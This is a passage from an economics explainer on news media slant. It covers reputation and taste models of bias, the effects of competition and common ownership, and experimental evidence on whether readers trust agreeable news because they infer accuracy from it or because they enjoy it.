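An obscure outlet has little to lose. For an outlet with a reputation of 0.8, a true scandal can add only a little to that reputation, while a false one would destroy it. At 0.9, the outlet withholds every scandal if verification is certain. In an earlier version of the model, published as the working paper *Media silence, feedback power and reputation* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2014), an outlet with a reputation of 0.75 and evidence that is right 60% of the time also never prints a scandal if the truth is sure to come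 out. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez add that an outlet that disliked risk would suppress even more. In the tax-cut example, disliking risk made honesty easier to sustain because slanting was the risky choice.

The model also implies something like an editorial standard, a minimum reliability that evidence must have before the outlet will ever print it. For an outlet with a reputation of 0.9, the minimum is 64% when μ is 0.5 and 82% when μ is 1. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez suggest that this is why prestigious papers demand better sourcing than small ones. Their examples include Seymour Hersh's account of the killing of Osama bin Laden. The *New Yorker*'s editor did not think Hersh had "the story nailed down", and the *London Review of Books* published it in 2015.

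The example fits the model, but it is equally consistent with the editor thinking the story was wrong. The model covers stories that an editor withholds despite believing they are probably true, and we can't tell from an anecdote like this what he believed. The theory has not been tested systematically.

Readers' prior beliefs can add to or offset an outlet's incentive to stay silent to avoid a check. Where readers think corruption is rare, agreeing with them also favours silence, so a country with a respected press and little perceived corruption may have more corruption than people think. Where readers think a scandal somewhat more likely than not, agreeing with them favours reporting one, while avoiding a check still favours silence. Over a middle range of priors these motives balance, and the outlet reports honestly. If readers are nearly sure of a scandal, the outlet reports one whatever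 its evidence.

If a false accusation harms readers more than a missed scandal, they may be better off when an outlet with weak evidence keeps quiet. When the two mistakes are equally harmful, suppression always hurts readers, and the harm won't show up in a count of published errors.

Suppose a normal outlet looks into 1,000 possible scandals, of which 500 are real. Its evidence points to a scandal in 400 of the real cases and 100 of the others. If it prints all 500 stories, it publishes 100 false ones and misses 100 real scandals, so a reader who believes its stories and takes silence to mean there was no scandal is right 800 times. If it instead withholds half of the stories, as an outlet with a reputation of 0.8 would if verification were certain, it publishes only 50 false stories and prints half as many corrections. But it misses 300 real scandals, and the reader is right only 650 times.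 The error rate among published stories is 20% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this loss.

In Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez's model, the outlet stops withholding scandals if readers also learn the truth often enough about stories it did not print, perhaps from a court or another newspaper. With a reputation of 0.8 and evidence that is right 80% of the time, the outlet prints every scandal it finds as long as the truth comes out after silence at least 21% as often as it does after publication. With a reputation of 0.3, 9% is enough. The truth can come out much less often after silence than after publication because an outlet that withholds good evidence of a scandal will usually turn out to have been wrong.

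## Rival outlets, common owners and divided audiences

When a newspaper gets a story wrong, its readers often learn this from another newspaper. The chance of verification μ therefore depends partly on how many rivals an outlet has and who owns them. Legal defences of a free press have long relied on the idea that beliefs converge on the truth when people hear more points of view. Gentzkow and Shapiro (*Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, 2008) note that this idea is only indirectly related to competition between media firms. Their 2006 model shows when such competition reduces slant and when it has no effect.

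### Rivals as checkers

Suppose one newspaper breaks the tax-cut story, and other outlets investigate and may learn what really happened. An outlet that learns the first report was false would risk its own reputation by confirming it. In the equilibrium the 2006 paper describes, independent rivals tell the truth about a story another outlet broke, and readers treat their reports as verification. The more independent rivals a newspaper has, the more likely they are to expose a slanted report, so slant falls as the number of independent outlets grows (Proposition 3).

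To see how fast it falls, suppose each rival independently has a 10% chance of learning the truth in time. With k rivals, the chance that at least one learns it is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which replaces μ. The other numbers are the same as in the running example.

| Independent rivals | Chance of verification μ | Slant σ, outlet's prior 0.5 | Slant σ, outlet's prior 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
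| 1 | 10% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 41% | 0 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 65% | 0 | 0.01 |

An outlet with no view of its own becomes honest once it has four rivals. An outlet that shares its readers' belief needs eleven.

The calculation makes two assumptions that favor competition. The first is that rivals gather their information separately, but ten newspapers that reprint the same agency story provide at most one check. The second is that a rival which follows up a story knows the truth and that readers know this, but a real correction is often another report that readers can't check.

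Suppose the rival is just like the first newspaper, with only a signal of its own, and readers expect both to be honest. The first newspaper reports that the tax cut worked, as readers expected, and the rival reports that it failed. The two reports cancel out, and readers still think there is a 75% chance that the tax cut worked. The first newspaper's reputation falls from 0.30 to 0.26, but the rival's falls to 0.09. If the rival had confirmed the story, its reputation would have risen to 0.35. A rival that merely has contrary evidence is therefore under the same pressure to slant as the newspaper it might correct. Proposition 3 requires rivals that can establish the truth, by obtaining the document or finding the witness, and can show readers that they have.

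### Sister papers

Now suppose that one company owns all the outlets, and that either all of them are high-quality or none are. A sister paper discovers that the group's first report was false. High-quality outlets never make mistakes, so readers would learn from a correction that the group is normal, and every paper's reputation would fall from 0.30 to zero. If the sister paper confirms the false report instead, the group's reputation stays at 0.30.

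Sister papers therefore confirm the first report whether or not it is true. Readers understand this, so they learn nothing from the confirmation. If readers have no other way to check the report, normal outlets misreport 29% of unwelcome signals, whether the company owns two papers or twenty (Proposition 4).

In this model, common ownership does harm by removing an independent check. This differs from the usual worry about press barons, since the model's owner has no political views and never tells an editor what to write. The harm would occur even if the owner cared only about the group's good name. Giving each paper its own newsroom and reputation would not obviously restore the check, because the owner would still bear the loss at the paper that made the mistake.

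### Readers who disagree with each other

So far, all readers have had the same prior. Now suppose half are believers, who think there is a 75% chance that the tax cut worked, and half are sceptics, who think there is a 75% chance that it failed. Each reader picks one of two outlets. Proposition 5 describes three kinds of equilibrium for such a market.

In a segmented equilibrium, one outlet slants toward believers and the other toward sceptics, and readers choose the outlet that slants their way. As in the running example, a believer expects a normal outlet on her side to be right 78.6% of the time. The other outlet, if it is normal, misreports 29% of its signals that the tax cut worked, and she thinks those signals are usually correct. She therefore expects it to be right only about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if she relies on her prior alone. The 30% chance that the outlet is high-quality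 raises the 64% to 75%, which is no better than her prior, so she gains nothing by reading it.

Sceptics use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. Each outlet ends up with readers who share a leaning, which gives it a reason to keep slanting its coverage toward them.

In an effective monopoly, all readers choose the same outlet, and its slant depends on the mix of their beliefs. If believers and sceptics are equal in number, any report that raises the outlet's reputation with one group lowers it by as much with the other, so the outlet has no reason to slant. If two-thirds of readers are believers, the outlet slants toward them, but it misreports only about 8% of its unwelcome signals, compared with 29% when all readers are believers. The sceptics' lower opinion of a slanted report offsets much of the reputation the outlet gains with the majority.

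In the third equilibrium, both outlets report their signals honestly, so readers have no reason to prefer either one and each outlet draws equally on both groups. Without verification, if believers become even a slight majority of one outlet's audience, that outlet begins to slant toward them, which gives its sceptics a reason to leave. A little verification makes the equilibrium more stable. When μ is 0.1 and the outlet's own prior is 0.5, the outlet keeps reporting honestly until one group makes up about 62% of its audience.

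The model doesn't predict which equilibrium a real market will reach. It shows that a second outlet can increase slant even when no reader has a taste for agreement, because it allows a mixed audience to split into two one-sided ones. Splitting also weakens the check in Proposition 3, because the outlet most eager to correct a story that pleased believers is the one serving sceptics, and believers don't read it.

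### Readers who enjoy agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, start from a different reader, one who likes to see her beliefs confirmed. The state in their model is a number, such as the growth rate of the economy. A newspaper receives data d, adds a slant s and prints n = d + s. A reader who believes the number is b and pays a price P for the paper gets utility

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P.

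Here ū is the basic value of reading a newspaper. The second term is the reader's loss from slant, which makes her spend time and effort working out the facts, and χ sets the size of that loss. The third is her discomfort at news that is far from what she believes, and φ is how strongly she prefers agreement. If φ is zero, she wants only accuracy and newspapers don't slant.

The slant that pleases her most balances the two costs. Setting the derivative of U with respect to s to zero gives

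s = [φ / (χ + φ)] × (b − d),

so the paper moves its report part of the way from the data to her belief. If φ and χ are equal, it moves halfway. Readers who expect growth of 3% when the data show 1% get a story that leaves an impression of 2%.

As with the Samarra reports, such a story need not contain anything false. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine two stories about a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One is headlined "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate but not the old one, and quotes a gloomy economist. The other is headlined "Turnaround in Sight", gives the small increase but not the rate itself, and quotes a cheerful stock-market strategist.

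Adding competitors to a monopoly newspaper does not improve accuracy if all readers have the same belief. Every paper chooses the slant that the monopolist would have chosen, and competition drives the price down to zero, the assumed cost of production. In the 2006 reputation model, by contrast, independent rivals facing a single kind of reader reduce slant and can eliminate it.

The two models make different predictions about how readers respond to a rival's accurate report. In the reputation model, readers learn from the report that the first outlet was wrong, and they think less of it. In the taste model, newspapers announce how they will slant before they see the data, and readers buy on that basis. They learn nothing new about their chosen paper from a rival's accurate report, and they would enjoy the rival less, so the slanting paper loses no readers when it is exposed.

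When readers' beliefs differ, competition makes slant worse. If beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and φ and χ both equal 1, a monopolist slants toward zero, the middle of the range. Two competing papers slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's belief.

They go that far because they compete less on price when they are further apart. With the right-hand paper at 1.5, a left-hand paper aiming at −1 would attract 54% of readers at a price of 2.71, in the model's units. By aiming at −1.5, it attracts only 50% but can charge 3.00, and its profit is about 2% higher. If it aimed any further left, the loss of readers would outweigh the higher price. Neither paper suits readers in the middle, who would have had one that did under monopoly.

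The figure of 1.5 comes from assuming evenly spread beliefs and squared costs, so real newspapers need not go that far. If readers' beliefs are too far apart, the papers also have to move inward to keep readers in the middle from giving up on news. The price motive can disappear when newspapers also sell their readers' attention to advertisers, as in a similar model by Gabszewicz, Laussel and Sonnac (2001) that Gentzkow and colleagues describe. Advertising makes each additional reader more valuable, which draws the papers back toward the middle and may make them free.

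The two theories also differ on common ownership. According to Mullainathan and Shleifer, one owner with two papers would aim them at different readers but would not slant them beyond the views of the most extreme readers, because the owner has no price war to avoid. Merging two rivals can therefore moderate slant in their model, while in the reputation model it removes a check on slant. The theories lead to different advice about foreign broadcasting too. Some proposals would expand Western news in the Arab world to correct false beliefs. Mullainathan and Shleifer warn that the new channels would mostly attract people who already sympathise with them, and that Al Jazeera might respond by becoming more extreme.

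Mullainathan and Shleifer use the term "conscientious reader" for someone who reads both papers. If papers slant only by leaving facts out, and one omits bad news while the other omits good news, this reader still sees all the facts. If all readers share the same beliefs, however, she gains nothing from a second paper, because both papers omit the same facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that diversity among readers matters more for accuracy than competition does.

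In that model, conscientious readers are too rare to affect what papers print. Xiang and Sarvary (2007), in *News Consumption and Media Bias*, treat such readers as a significant part of the market, citing survey evidence that up to 20% of consumers cross-check outlets with opposing politics. Their model also limits how far an outlet can slant a story. An outlet can pay extra to collect twice as many facts as it has room for, then print the half it prefers. If 60% of the collected facts are favourable, the favourable share of the printed story can range from 20% to 100%.

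Xiang and Sarvary find that slant can increase when there are more conscientious readers. Two outlets that omit different facts can give a conscientious reader who reads both more information than two fairly balanced outlets would, so her custom doesn't reliably discourage slant. She may end up better informed, while everyone who reads a single outlet gets a more slanted account.

Readers can also prefer like-minded news without enjoying it or treating agreement as a sign of quality. Gentzkow and colleagues explain this with a newspaper that must reduce complicated evidence to an endorsement of one of two parties. A reader who would vote for the right unless the case for the left was very strong wants a paper that endorses the left only in such cases, and competition gives her one. This makes readers better off if they differ in what they want from government. But if they differ only in their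 beliefs about the facts, some of them must be mistaken, and a paper that fits their mistakes may leave them worse informed. Competition may also lead people who would have ignored a centrist paper to read something, so the overall effect can be good or bad.

### Evidence from television and newspapers

In their 2006 paper, Gentzkow and Shapiro tested the effect of competition on bias by comparing local television coverage of the 2000 presidential election in 58 American markets. They found less bias in markets with more stations. Each additional station was associated with a reduction of 0.0057 in their measure of bias (standard error 0.0025, 95% confidence interval about 0.001 to 0.011). This is evidence of some reduction, but its size is very uncertain.

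A fall in bias as stations multiply fits the reputation model better than the taste model, in which more outlets leave slant unchanged or increase it. But it also fits other explanations. In one, owners slant the news because they want a particular candidate to win. In the simple version of this theory that Gentzkow and colleagues set out, readers go to whichever outlet is less biased, so two competing outlets both end up unbiased, even if their owners support the same side. The fall in bias could therefore come from competition restraining partisan owners, even if reputation and checking played no part.

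Places with many stations also tend to be big cities, which differ from small markets in many ways. If big-city audiences are more politically mixed, Proposition 5 suggests that stations there would slant less regardless of how many competitors they had. Comparing markets at a single election can't separate the effect of competition from that of a mixed audience, or show what would have happened in one market if another station had opened.

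In *What Drives Media Slant*, a much larger study concerning readers and owners, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured the political language of 433 American daily newspapers. They picked out 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other in congressional speeches in 2005. Republicans, for example, said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The slant index rates each newspaper by how closely its news coverage resembles the speech of a Republican or a Democrat.

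Newspapers in more Republican places used more Republican language. Differences in readers' politics accounted for about 22% of the variation in slant within states, while differences between owners accounted for about 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Papers with the same owner had similar slants, with a correlation of 0.29, but chains tend to own papers in similar places, and the correlation fell to 0.09 after Gentzkow and Shapiro controlled for the state and the politics of each paper's market. By one benchmark, 63% of the variation in the slant index among newspapers is measurement error, so readers' politics explain a larger share of the real differences than 22% suggests.

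Gentzkow and Shapiro examined whether newspapers had shaped their readers' politics instead of following them. They used churchgoing between 1972 and 1998, which predicts how a place votes but is unlikely to depend on the slant of its newspaper in 2005. The estimated effect of readers' politics on slant stayed about the same size, though it was less precise. Stories from newspapers' Washington bureaus, whose staff mostly live in Washington, also leaned toward the politics of readers back home, which suggests that the slant doesn't come only from local reporters sharing their neighbours' views.

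Newspapers seem to profit from catering to their readers. Within a single market, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in more Republican postal districts. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that a typical paper would lose about 18% of its circulation if it moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant, although the standard error is 10 percentage points. The average paper's slant was already close to the most profitable one.

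This evidence supports the view that slant follows the audience. It doesn't show why readers prefer like-minded papers, because a reader who enjoys agreement and one who takes it as a sign of accuracy would buy the same newspaper. Distinguishing these motives requires experiments that change what readers know about the truth. The index also doesn't show which papers are accurate. It compares newspapers with one another and with politicians, so a paper in a Republican town could use Republican phrases and get every fact right.

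The ownership result is evidence against the idea that owners generally impose their politics on the news. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that owners may still influence coverage of subjects in which they have a strong interest, and they cite work showing that newspapers covered the Telecommunications Act of 1996 more favorably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. The result doesn't test Proposition 4, which is about whether papers with one owner correct each other. The owner in that proposition has no politics to impose, and a chain with papers in distant cities has few readers who could compare them. Common ownership could therefore remove a check on a newspaper group's mistakes without affecting the index.

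The study also provides little evidence about competition, because only a handful of the newspapers had a competitor in the same city and the model treats each one as a local monopolist. To study direct competition, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson looked at the early twentieth century, when many American towns had several dailies and papers were commonly Republican or Democratic. Their *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (2014) found that households preferred papers of their own party and that newspapers used their politics to set themselves apart from competitors. This looks more like a segmented market than like rivals keeping each other honest. But a town with a paper for each party could still have had better-checked news than a town with only one paper, and data on party affiliation can't show whether it did.

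Laboratory experiments can test how the number of outlets affects bias, because the experimenter sets that number. Gentzkow and colleagues report that Isabelle Brocas, Juan Carrillo and Simon Wilkie (2011) combined such experiments with a model of outlets that want to promote a candidate. An outlet in the model can slant its own news and can also obscure a rival's, so that readers learn nothing from it. Two opposing outlets are too few to eliminate bias. With two outlets on each side, bias disappears, because an outlet that is slightly more informative than its ally takes all the readers who favour that viewpoint. The experiments generally supported these predictions. They suggest that bias depends on whether an outlet has a competitor for its own readers as well as a political opponent, but they concern outlets with political aims, so they don't show that a source worried about its reputation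 would behave the same way.

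## Do readers infer accuracy from agreement, or do they enjoy it?

The effect of competition on slant depends partly on whether readers take agreement with their beliefs as a sign of accuracy or enjoy it for its own sake, as they do in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model.

### Why sales and ratings cannot settle it

Suppose two believers in the tax cut subscribe to the same newspaper, which slants toward believers. One cares only about accuracy and chose it because she expects the sceptics' paper to be wrong more often. The other thinks both papers make mistakes equally often, but chose it because reading the sceptics' paper annoys her. Sales figures can't distinguish the two. A survey may not either, because someone asked which paper she trusts might name the one she likes.

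The two explanations predict the same data, so more of the same data will not help to choose between them. Economists call this an identification problem. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, describe it as a major obstacle to measuring how much each motive matters.

A third kind of reader sincerely believes that her newspaper is more accurate, but only because she would like its reports to be true. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. She is influenced by what she wants to hear, like readers who enjoy agreement, but she ends up believing the newspaper is more accurate, like readers who infer accuracy from agreement.

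To tell these readers apart, an experimenter has to change what they know or what they are paid for.

| What changes | Reader who infers accuracy | Reader who enjoys agreement | Motivated reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns how accurate each outlet is | No longer prefers the agreeable outlet | Still prefers it | Prefers it less, if she accepts the figures |
| She earns money for judging accuracy correctly | Judges as before | Stops rating the agreeable outlet higher, but still buys it | Still rates it higher |
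| She learns that an outlet slants her way | Wants it less | May want it more | May not admit that the slant makes it less accurate |
| Both types of source are equally likely to agree with her | Rates agreeable and disagreeable sources the same | Rates them the same if paid to be accurate | Rates the agreeable source higher |

### The classic evidence and its two readings

Gentzkow and Shapiro supported their 2006 account of readers with opinion polls and older psychology experiments. In Pew Research Center polls, conservatives were more likely than liberals to say that they could believe what Fox News reported. Readers who infer accuracy from agreement would answer this way, but so would readers who wanted to show support for their own side, since Pew did not pay people for correct answers.

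The best-known experiment is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They chose 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of whom supported capital punishment and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study compared different states, and the other compared the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The experimenters swapped the two studies' methods for half the students, so a preference for one method could not explain the results.

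Students thought a study was better conducted when it supported their view. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the study that found none, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) quotes some of their reasons. One supporter praised the careful choice of states when the comparison found deterrence, while another complained that the choice of states was full of flaws when the same comparison found none.

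MacCoun also describes two studies by Koehler (1993). In one, Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them research of high or low quality. They rated research more favourably when it fitted those beliefs, and the effect was larger when the beliefs were strong. In the other, professionals on opposite sides of the debate about extrasensory perception favoured research that supported their side.

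These results fit Bayesian inference. A study that reaches a wrong conclusion is more likely to contain a flaw, so a reader who doubts the conclusion has reason to doubt the study. The effect should also grow with the strength of the belief, as Koehler found. Koehler's results on fictitious issues are especially hard to explain by taste, because readers had no long attachment to either side.

It can even make sense to check unwelcome claims more closely than welcome ones. In a 1977 experiment by Mahoney that MacCoun describes, experts reviewed versions of a manuscript with the same methods but different results. Those who received unwelcome results were more likely to notice a technical mistake that Mahoney had made by accident. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, likewise found that people argued against unwelcome claims about gun control and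 affirmative action but accepted welcome ones uncritically. Looking hardest for mistakes where they are most likely is a good use of time, but a reader who never checks welcome claims will not find the mistakes in them.

The best reply to the Bayesian reading comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper. They accepted that the students' uneven ratings of the studies might be defensible, but objected that the students then used the evidence to strengthen the same belief that had justified rating it unevenly. After reading one study on each side, supporters of capital punishment said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

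A careful Bayesian avoids this double counting. In the tax-cut example, two conflicting reports from equally good sources cancel out, so the reader remains 75% sure that the tax cut worked. If she first adjusts each source's reputation and then uses the new reputations to weigh the same reports, she becomes 78% sure. A sceptic making the same mistake would move the other way, so the two would end up further apart even though the evidence should not have changed either's view.

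However, people probably do not usually move apart in this way. Lord and his colleagues asked students how much their own views had changed, and people may be poor judges of that. Later researchers measured attitudes before and after the reading, and none of the replications that did this found polarisation, according to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020). *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) describes polarisation as real but infrequent.

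The original experiment also had no control group, since every student read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock repeated it with 118 people online and got much the same results, including self-reported polarization. They also randomly assigned other people to read different mixtures of studies, and neither those with moderate initial views nor those with extreme ones moved against the evidence. Among people with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in deterrence by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by about 0.24. Among people with extreme views, the estimates were a rise of 0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a fall of 0.31.

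People therefore seem to rate a study lower when it contradicts their beliefs while still learning from it, much as the tax-cut reader changes her mind and thinks less of the newspaper. This is good evidence that inference plays some part. Enjoyment could also play a part, because a person could enjoy studies that agree with them and still learn from the others.

### Telling readers which way an outlet leans

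Chopra and colleagues separated the two motives by telling people what an outlet had left out. They used a report by the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of American legislation. The office estimated that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs, so each party would like one figure and dislike the other.

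The *Boston Herald* had published one article that gave only the job losses and another that gave both figures. Chopra and colleagues told all participants about both estimates, then told a random half about the one-sided article and the other half about the balanced one. Finally, they offered a free weekly newsletter of the *Herald*'s economic stories. A second experiment tested left-wing slant, using an article about a Republican health plan. The article mentioned the rise in the number of uninsured people but not the fall in the deficit.

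Learning that the newsletter slants toward either side should make readers less interested in it if they want only accuracy, while readers who want only agreement should be more interested if it slants toward their own side. The table shows how the one-sided article changed the views and choices of 5,014 Biden and Trump voters, compared with the balanced article. Between 16% and 19% of those who heard about the balanced article signed up for the newsletter.

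| Voters and slant | Change in perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Change in sign-ups (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden voters, slant to the right | −0.90 | −8.6 | −11.9 to −5.3 |
| Biden voters, slant to the left | −0.72 | −2.6 | −6.4 to 1.2 |
| Trump voters, slant to the left | −0.54 | −5.2 | −10.0 to −0.4 |
| Trump voters, slant to the right | −0.17 | +0.5 | −3.6 to 4.5 |

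The results for Biden voters are hard to explain by a concern for accuracy alone. They thought a slant to the left made the newsletter much less accurate, almost as much as a slant to the right did, but the left slant deterred far fewer of them from signing up. If sign-ups had fallen in proportion to perceived accuracy, the left slant would have reduced them by about 6.9 percentage points instead of 2.6.

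The results for Trump voters can be explained without a taste for agreement. Slant toward their side barely reduced their estimate of the newsletter's accuracy. The same proportional calculation predicts a fall in sign-ups of only 1.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error. These voters behaved much like readers in the 2006 model, who want accuracy but find less fault with an outlet that leans their way.

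Chopra and colleagues estimated how much each motive contributes by modelling the value of the newsletter to a reader as

u = ū + αs + βb + ε.

Here s is how accurate she thinks the newsletter is, b is how far she thinks it leans toward her side, and ε covers everything else that affects her choice. s and b are measured in standard deviations. The estimates are α = 0.241 and β = 0.345, so accuracy gets about 41% of the combined weight. The standard error of that share is 11 percentage points, so the estimates are consistent with an even split. Accuracy's share was 35% for Biden voters and 58% for Trump voters, but the estimate for Trump voters is too imprecise to show a difference.

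Readers might also want one-sided news because they expect the outlet to pick out the facts that matter most to them, as with newspapers that endorse a party. In a separate experiment, Chopra and colleagues asked people why the *Herald* had reported only one figure. About 54% mentioned political bias, while 2% suggested that the outlet was selecting facts in this way. That makes this explanation less likely, though the researchers don't rule it out.

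It is less clear how far the 41% applies elsewhere. The newsletter was free, only about 3% of participants had read the *Herald* in the past year, and few people lose anything by misunderstanding economic policy. Readers may value accuracy more when a mistake would cost them money.

### When agreement carries no information

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed a test in which a Bayesian would learn nothing about a source from whether it agreed with her. He asked questions with numerical answers, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each participant gave a guess she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. She then received a message saying either that the true answer was above her guess or that it was below. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and she estimated the chance that the source was always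 right.

Each participant thought "above" and "below" equally likely, so both sources were equally likely to send her either message, and the message should not have changed her estimate of which source sent it. In the 2006 model's terms, Thaler had set θ to 0.5, the one prior at which a report cannot affect a source's reputation. He also rewarded accuracy with points that raised participants' chance of winning a $10 bonus.

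Thaler analysed 987 people, 897 of whom preferred one of the two main American parties. They thought that messages favouring their party's position were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages against it (standard error 0.6). They trusted favourable messages about 4 points more than messages on neutral topics, and unfavourable ones about 5 points less. The gap between favourable and unfavourable messages appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Thaler found it again in a new sample a year later.

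On political topics, people trusted the false source more than the true one, by 6 percentage points. Someone whose guess is too high gets a message from the false source that the answer is even higher. If she guessed too high partly because she would like the answer to be high, she would also rather believe that message.

The test works only if people report the middle of their beliefs correctly. Thaler checked this by looking at guesses exactly halfway between a person's own upper and lower bounds, and found a similar result. He also considered whether people were just cheering for their party. Half of them could revise their guesses after seeing the message, and they followed favourable messages more often than unfavourable ones, which suggests they believed the favourable ones.

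The payment was a weak deterrent to wishful thinking, though. Someone who should have answered 50% but answered 55% lost only 0.25 points out of 100 on average. Larger stakes might have reduced the gap.

Thaler's experiment shows that wishes affect people's judgements of accuracy, even when they are paid to be right. It can't show how much of people's ordinary preference for news they agree with comes from wishful thinking, because its design removed any good reason to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy.

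*Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports that people with higher cognitive ability judged news more accurately, even when the correct answer contradicted their own position. But on some topics, higher ability went with more motivated reasoning. Complex topics also produced more motivated reasoning than simple ones. If this holds generally, motivated reasoning will be most common on complex subjects such as tax policy, where the truth also comes out late.

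### Hiding the outlet's name

Gallup and the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, built a news website where 3,432 people rated the trustworthiness of real articles from seven outlets (*An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media*, 2018). The website showed a randomly chosen group of participants which outlet each article came from and hid this from the rest.

When the outlet's name was hidden, Democrats and Republicans rated Fox News articles almost the same, at 3.26 and 3.31 out of 5. When it was shown, Democrats rated them 2.10 and Republicans 3.95. (These figures are for articles shown without pictures.) For the *New York Times*, the parties' ratings were already a full point apart when the name was hidden, and the gap grew to 2.14 points when it was shown.

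A second round, during the 2020 election campaign, had 1,550 users and eventually 11 outlets. In Gallup/Knight Foundation's *NewsLens 2020* (2021), partisans rated articles from politically friendly outlets 1.37 stars higher than those from hostile ones when they could see the outlet's name, and 0.51 stars higher when they could not. Seeing the name accounts for 0.86 stars of the 1.37-star gap, or more than half. With names hidden, Democrats still rated articles from friendly outlets 0.67 stars higher, while Republicans rated both kinds about the same.

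These results separate the effect of an article from the effect of its publisher, but they don't separate inference from enjoyment. A sensible reader who can't check an article should use the reputation its outlet has built over years, but a partisan who just dislikes Fox News would also rate its articles lower on seeing the name. The gap that remains when names are hidden is ambiguous too, because the outlets ranged from the Associated Press to Breitbart and some of their articles may have been better than others.

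The reputation model predicts that disagreement lowers a source's reputation more than agreement raises it, and the 2020 ratings fit this prediction. Showing an outlet's name lowered ratings of hostile outlets by 0.80 stars and raised ratings of friendly outlets by only 0.06. But friendly outlets already averaged 4.14 stars out of 5 without their names, so they had less room to rise. In 2017, showing the name clearly raised Republicans' ratings of friendly outlets too.

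People's reading choices are more informative. When outlet names were visible, partisans on average chose 36% of their articles from friendly outlets, 33% from neutral ones and 31% from hostile ones. People who read mainly for the pleasure of agreement would presumably have favored friendly outlets more. Instead, partisans read the other side's news and then gave it low ratings. Some may have opened hostile articles to scoff at them, however. The users were also unusual, since 84% had a four-year college degree.

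### How much each account can claim

Neither inference nor enjoyment fully explains readers' choices. Slant toward their own side put off fewer Biden voters than it should have if readers cared only about accuracy. But friendly slant did not significantly increase sign-ups in either party, which it should have done if readers cared only about agreement.

The best available figure is Chopra and colleagues' rough split of 41% for accuracy and 59% for agreement. It probably overstates the share of sound inference, because it counts any belief about accuracy as a concern for accuracy, and Thaler's experiment shows that some of these beliefs are wishful. The classic experiments can't improve on this figure, because Bayesian readers and partisan readers would both produce their main result.

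Agreement may also matter less than other influences on what people believe. Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, studied how well Americans tell true political news from false. Whether a story suited a person's party affected their answers, but socioeconomic differences had up to ten times as much effect.

The distinction matters because verification works better on readers who infer accuracy from agreement than on motivated reasoners, who enjoy the agreement itself. It corrects the mistaken inference and removes the outlet's reward for encouraging it. Motivated reasoners may accept a plain fact such as a football score, but they can also dismiss an unwelcome fact-check by deciding that the fact-checker is unreliable.

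Readers who enjoy agreement can keep preferring news that agrees with them even when they fully accept a check of its accuracy. Chopra and colleagues estimate that a newspaper that became one standard deviation less agreeable would have to seem about 1.4 standard deviations more accurate to stay equally appealing. In earlier work, they studied how adding a fact-checking service affected demand for news, and concluded that fact-checking doesn't necessarily reduce political segregation among readers.

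## How small biases grow into lasting distrust

A reader who wants only accuracy can also stay loyal to an inaccurate source permanently. The 2006 model doesn't explain how, because it ends soon after a single report. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024; journal version 2025) models a reader who sees a long series of stories and never learns the truth about any of them.

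A reader works out which sources to trust by comparing their reports with her own reasoning. If her reasoning has a slight bias she doesn't know about, she can end up trusting a partisan source more than a better neutral one, no matter how many stories she reads.

### Checking the news against one's own reasoning

Each story in the model is about a different fact, such as how well masks prevent infection or how much fraud occurred in an election. The state ω is now a number that measures how far the truth lies above or below what people expected. Each fact also has a conservative position r, the value conservatives would argue for, while liberals would argue for −r. Neither side is right more often than the other, so ω and r are uncorrelated.

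The reader also forms a view of her own. On masks, she might think about whether cloth stops droplets and remember which of her friends fell ill. Four correlations describe her and the source:

- a, her accuracy, is the correlation between her reasoning and the truth.
- b, her bias, is the correlation between her reasoning and the conservative position. It is negative if she leans left.
- α, the source's accuracy, is the correlation between its reports and the truth.
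- β, the source's bias, is the correlation between its reports and the conservative position.

In standard units, her reasoning is x = aω + br + noise, and the source's report is s = αω + βr + noise. The two noise terms are unrelated, so over many stories the correlation between her reasoning and the reports settles at

aα + bβ.

She knows that her reasoning is weak, and she even knows the value of a. Her only mistake is to be certain that b is zero. She therefore thinks the correlation equals a times the source's accuracy, and she divides by a to find that accuracy. Her long-run trust in the source is

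(aα + bβ) / a = α + bβ/a.

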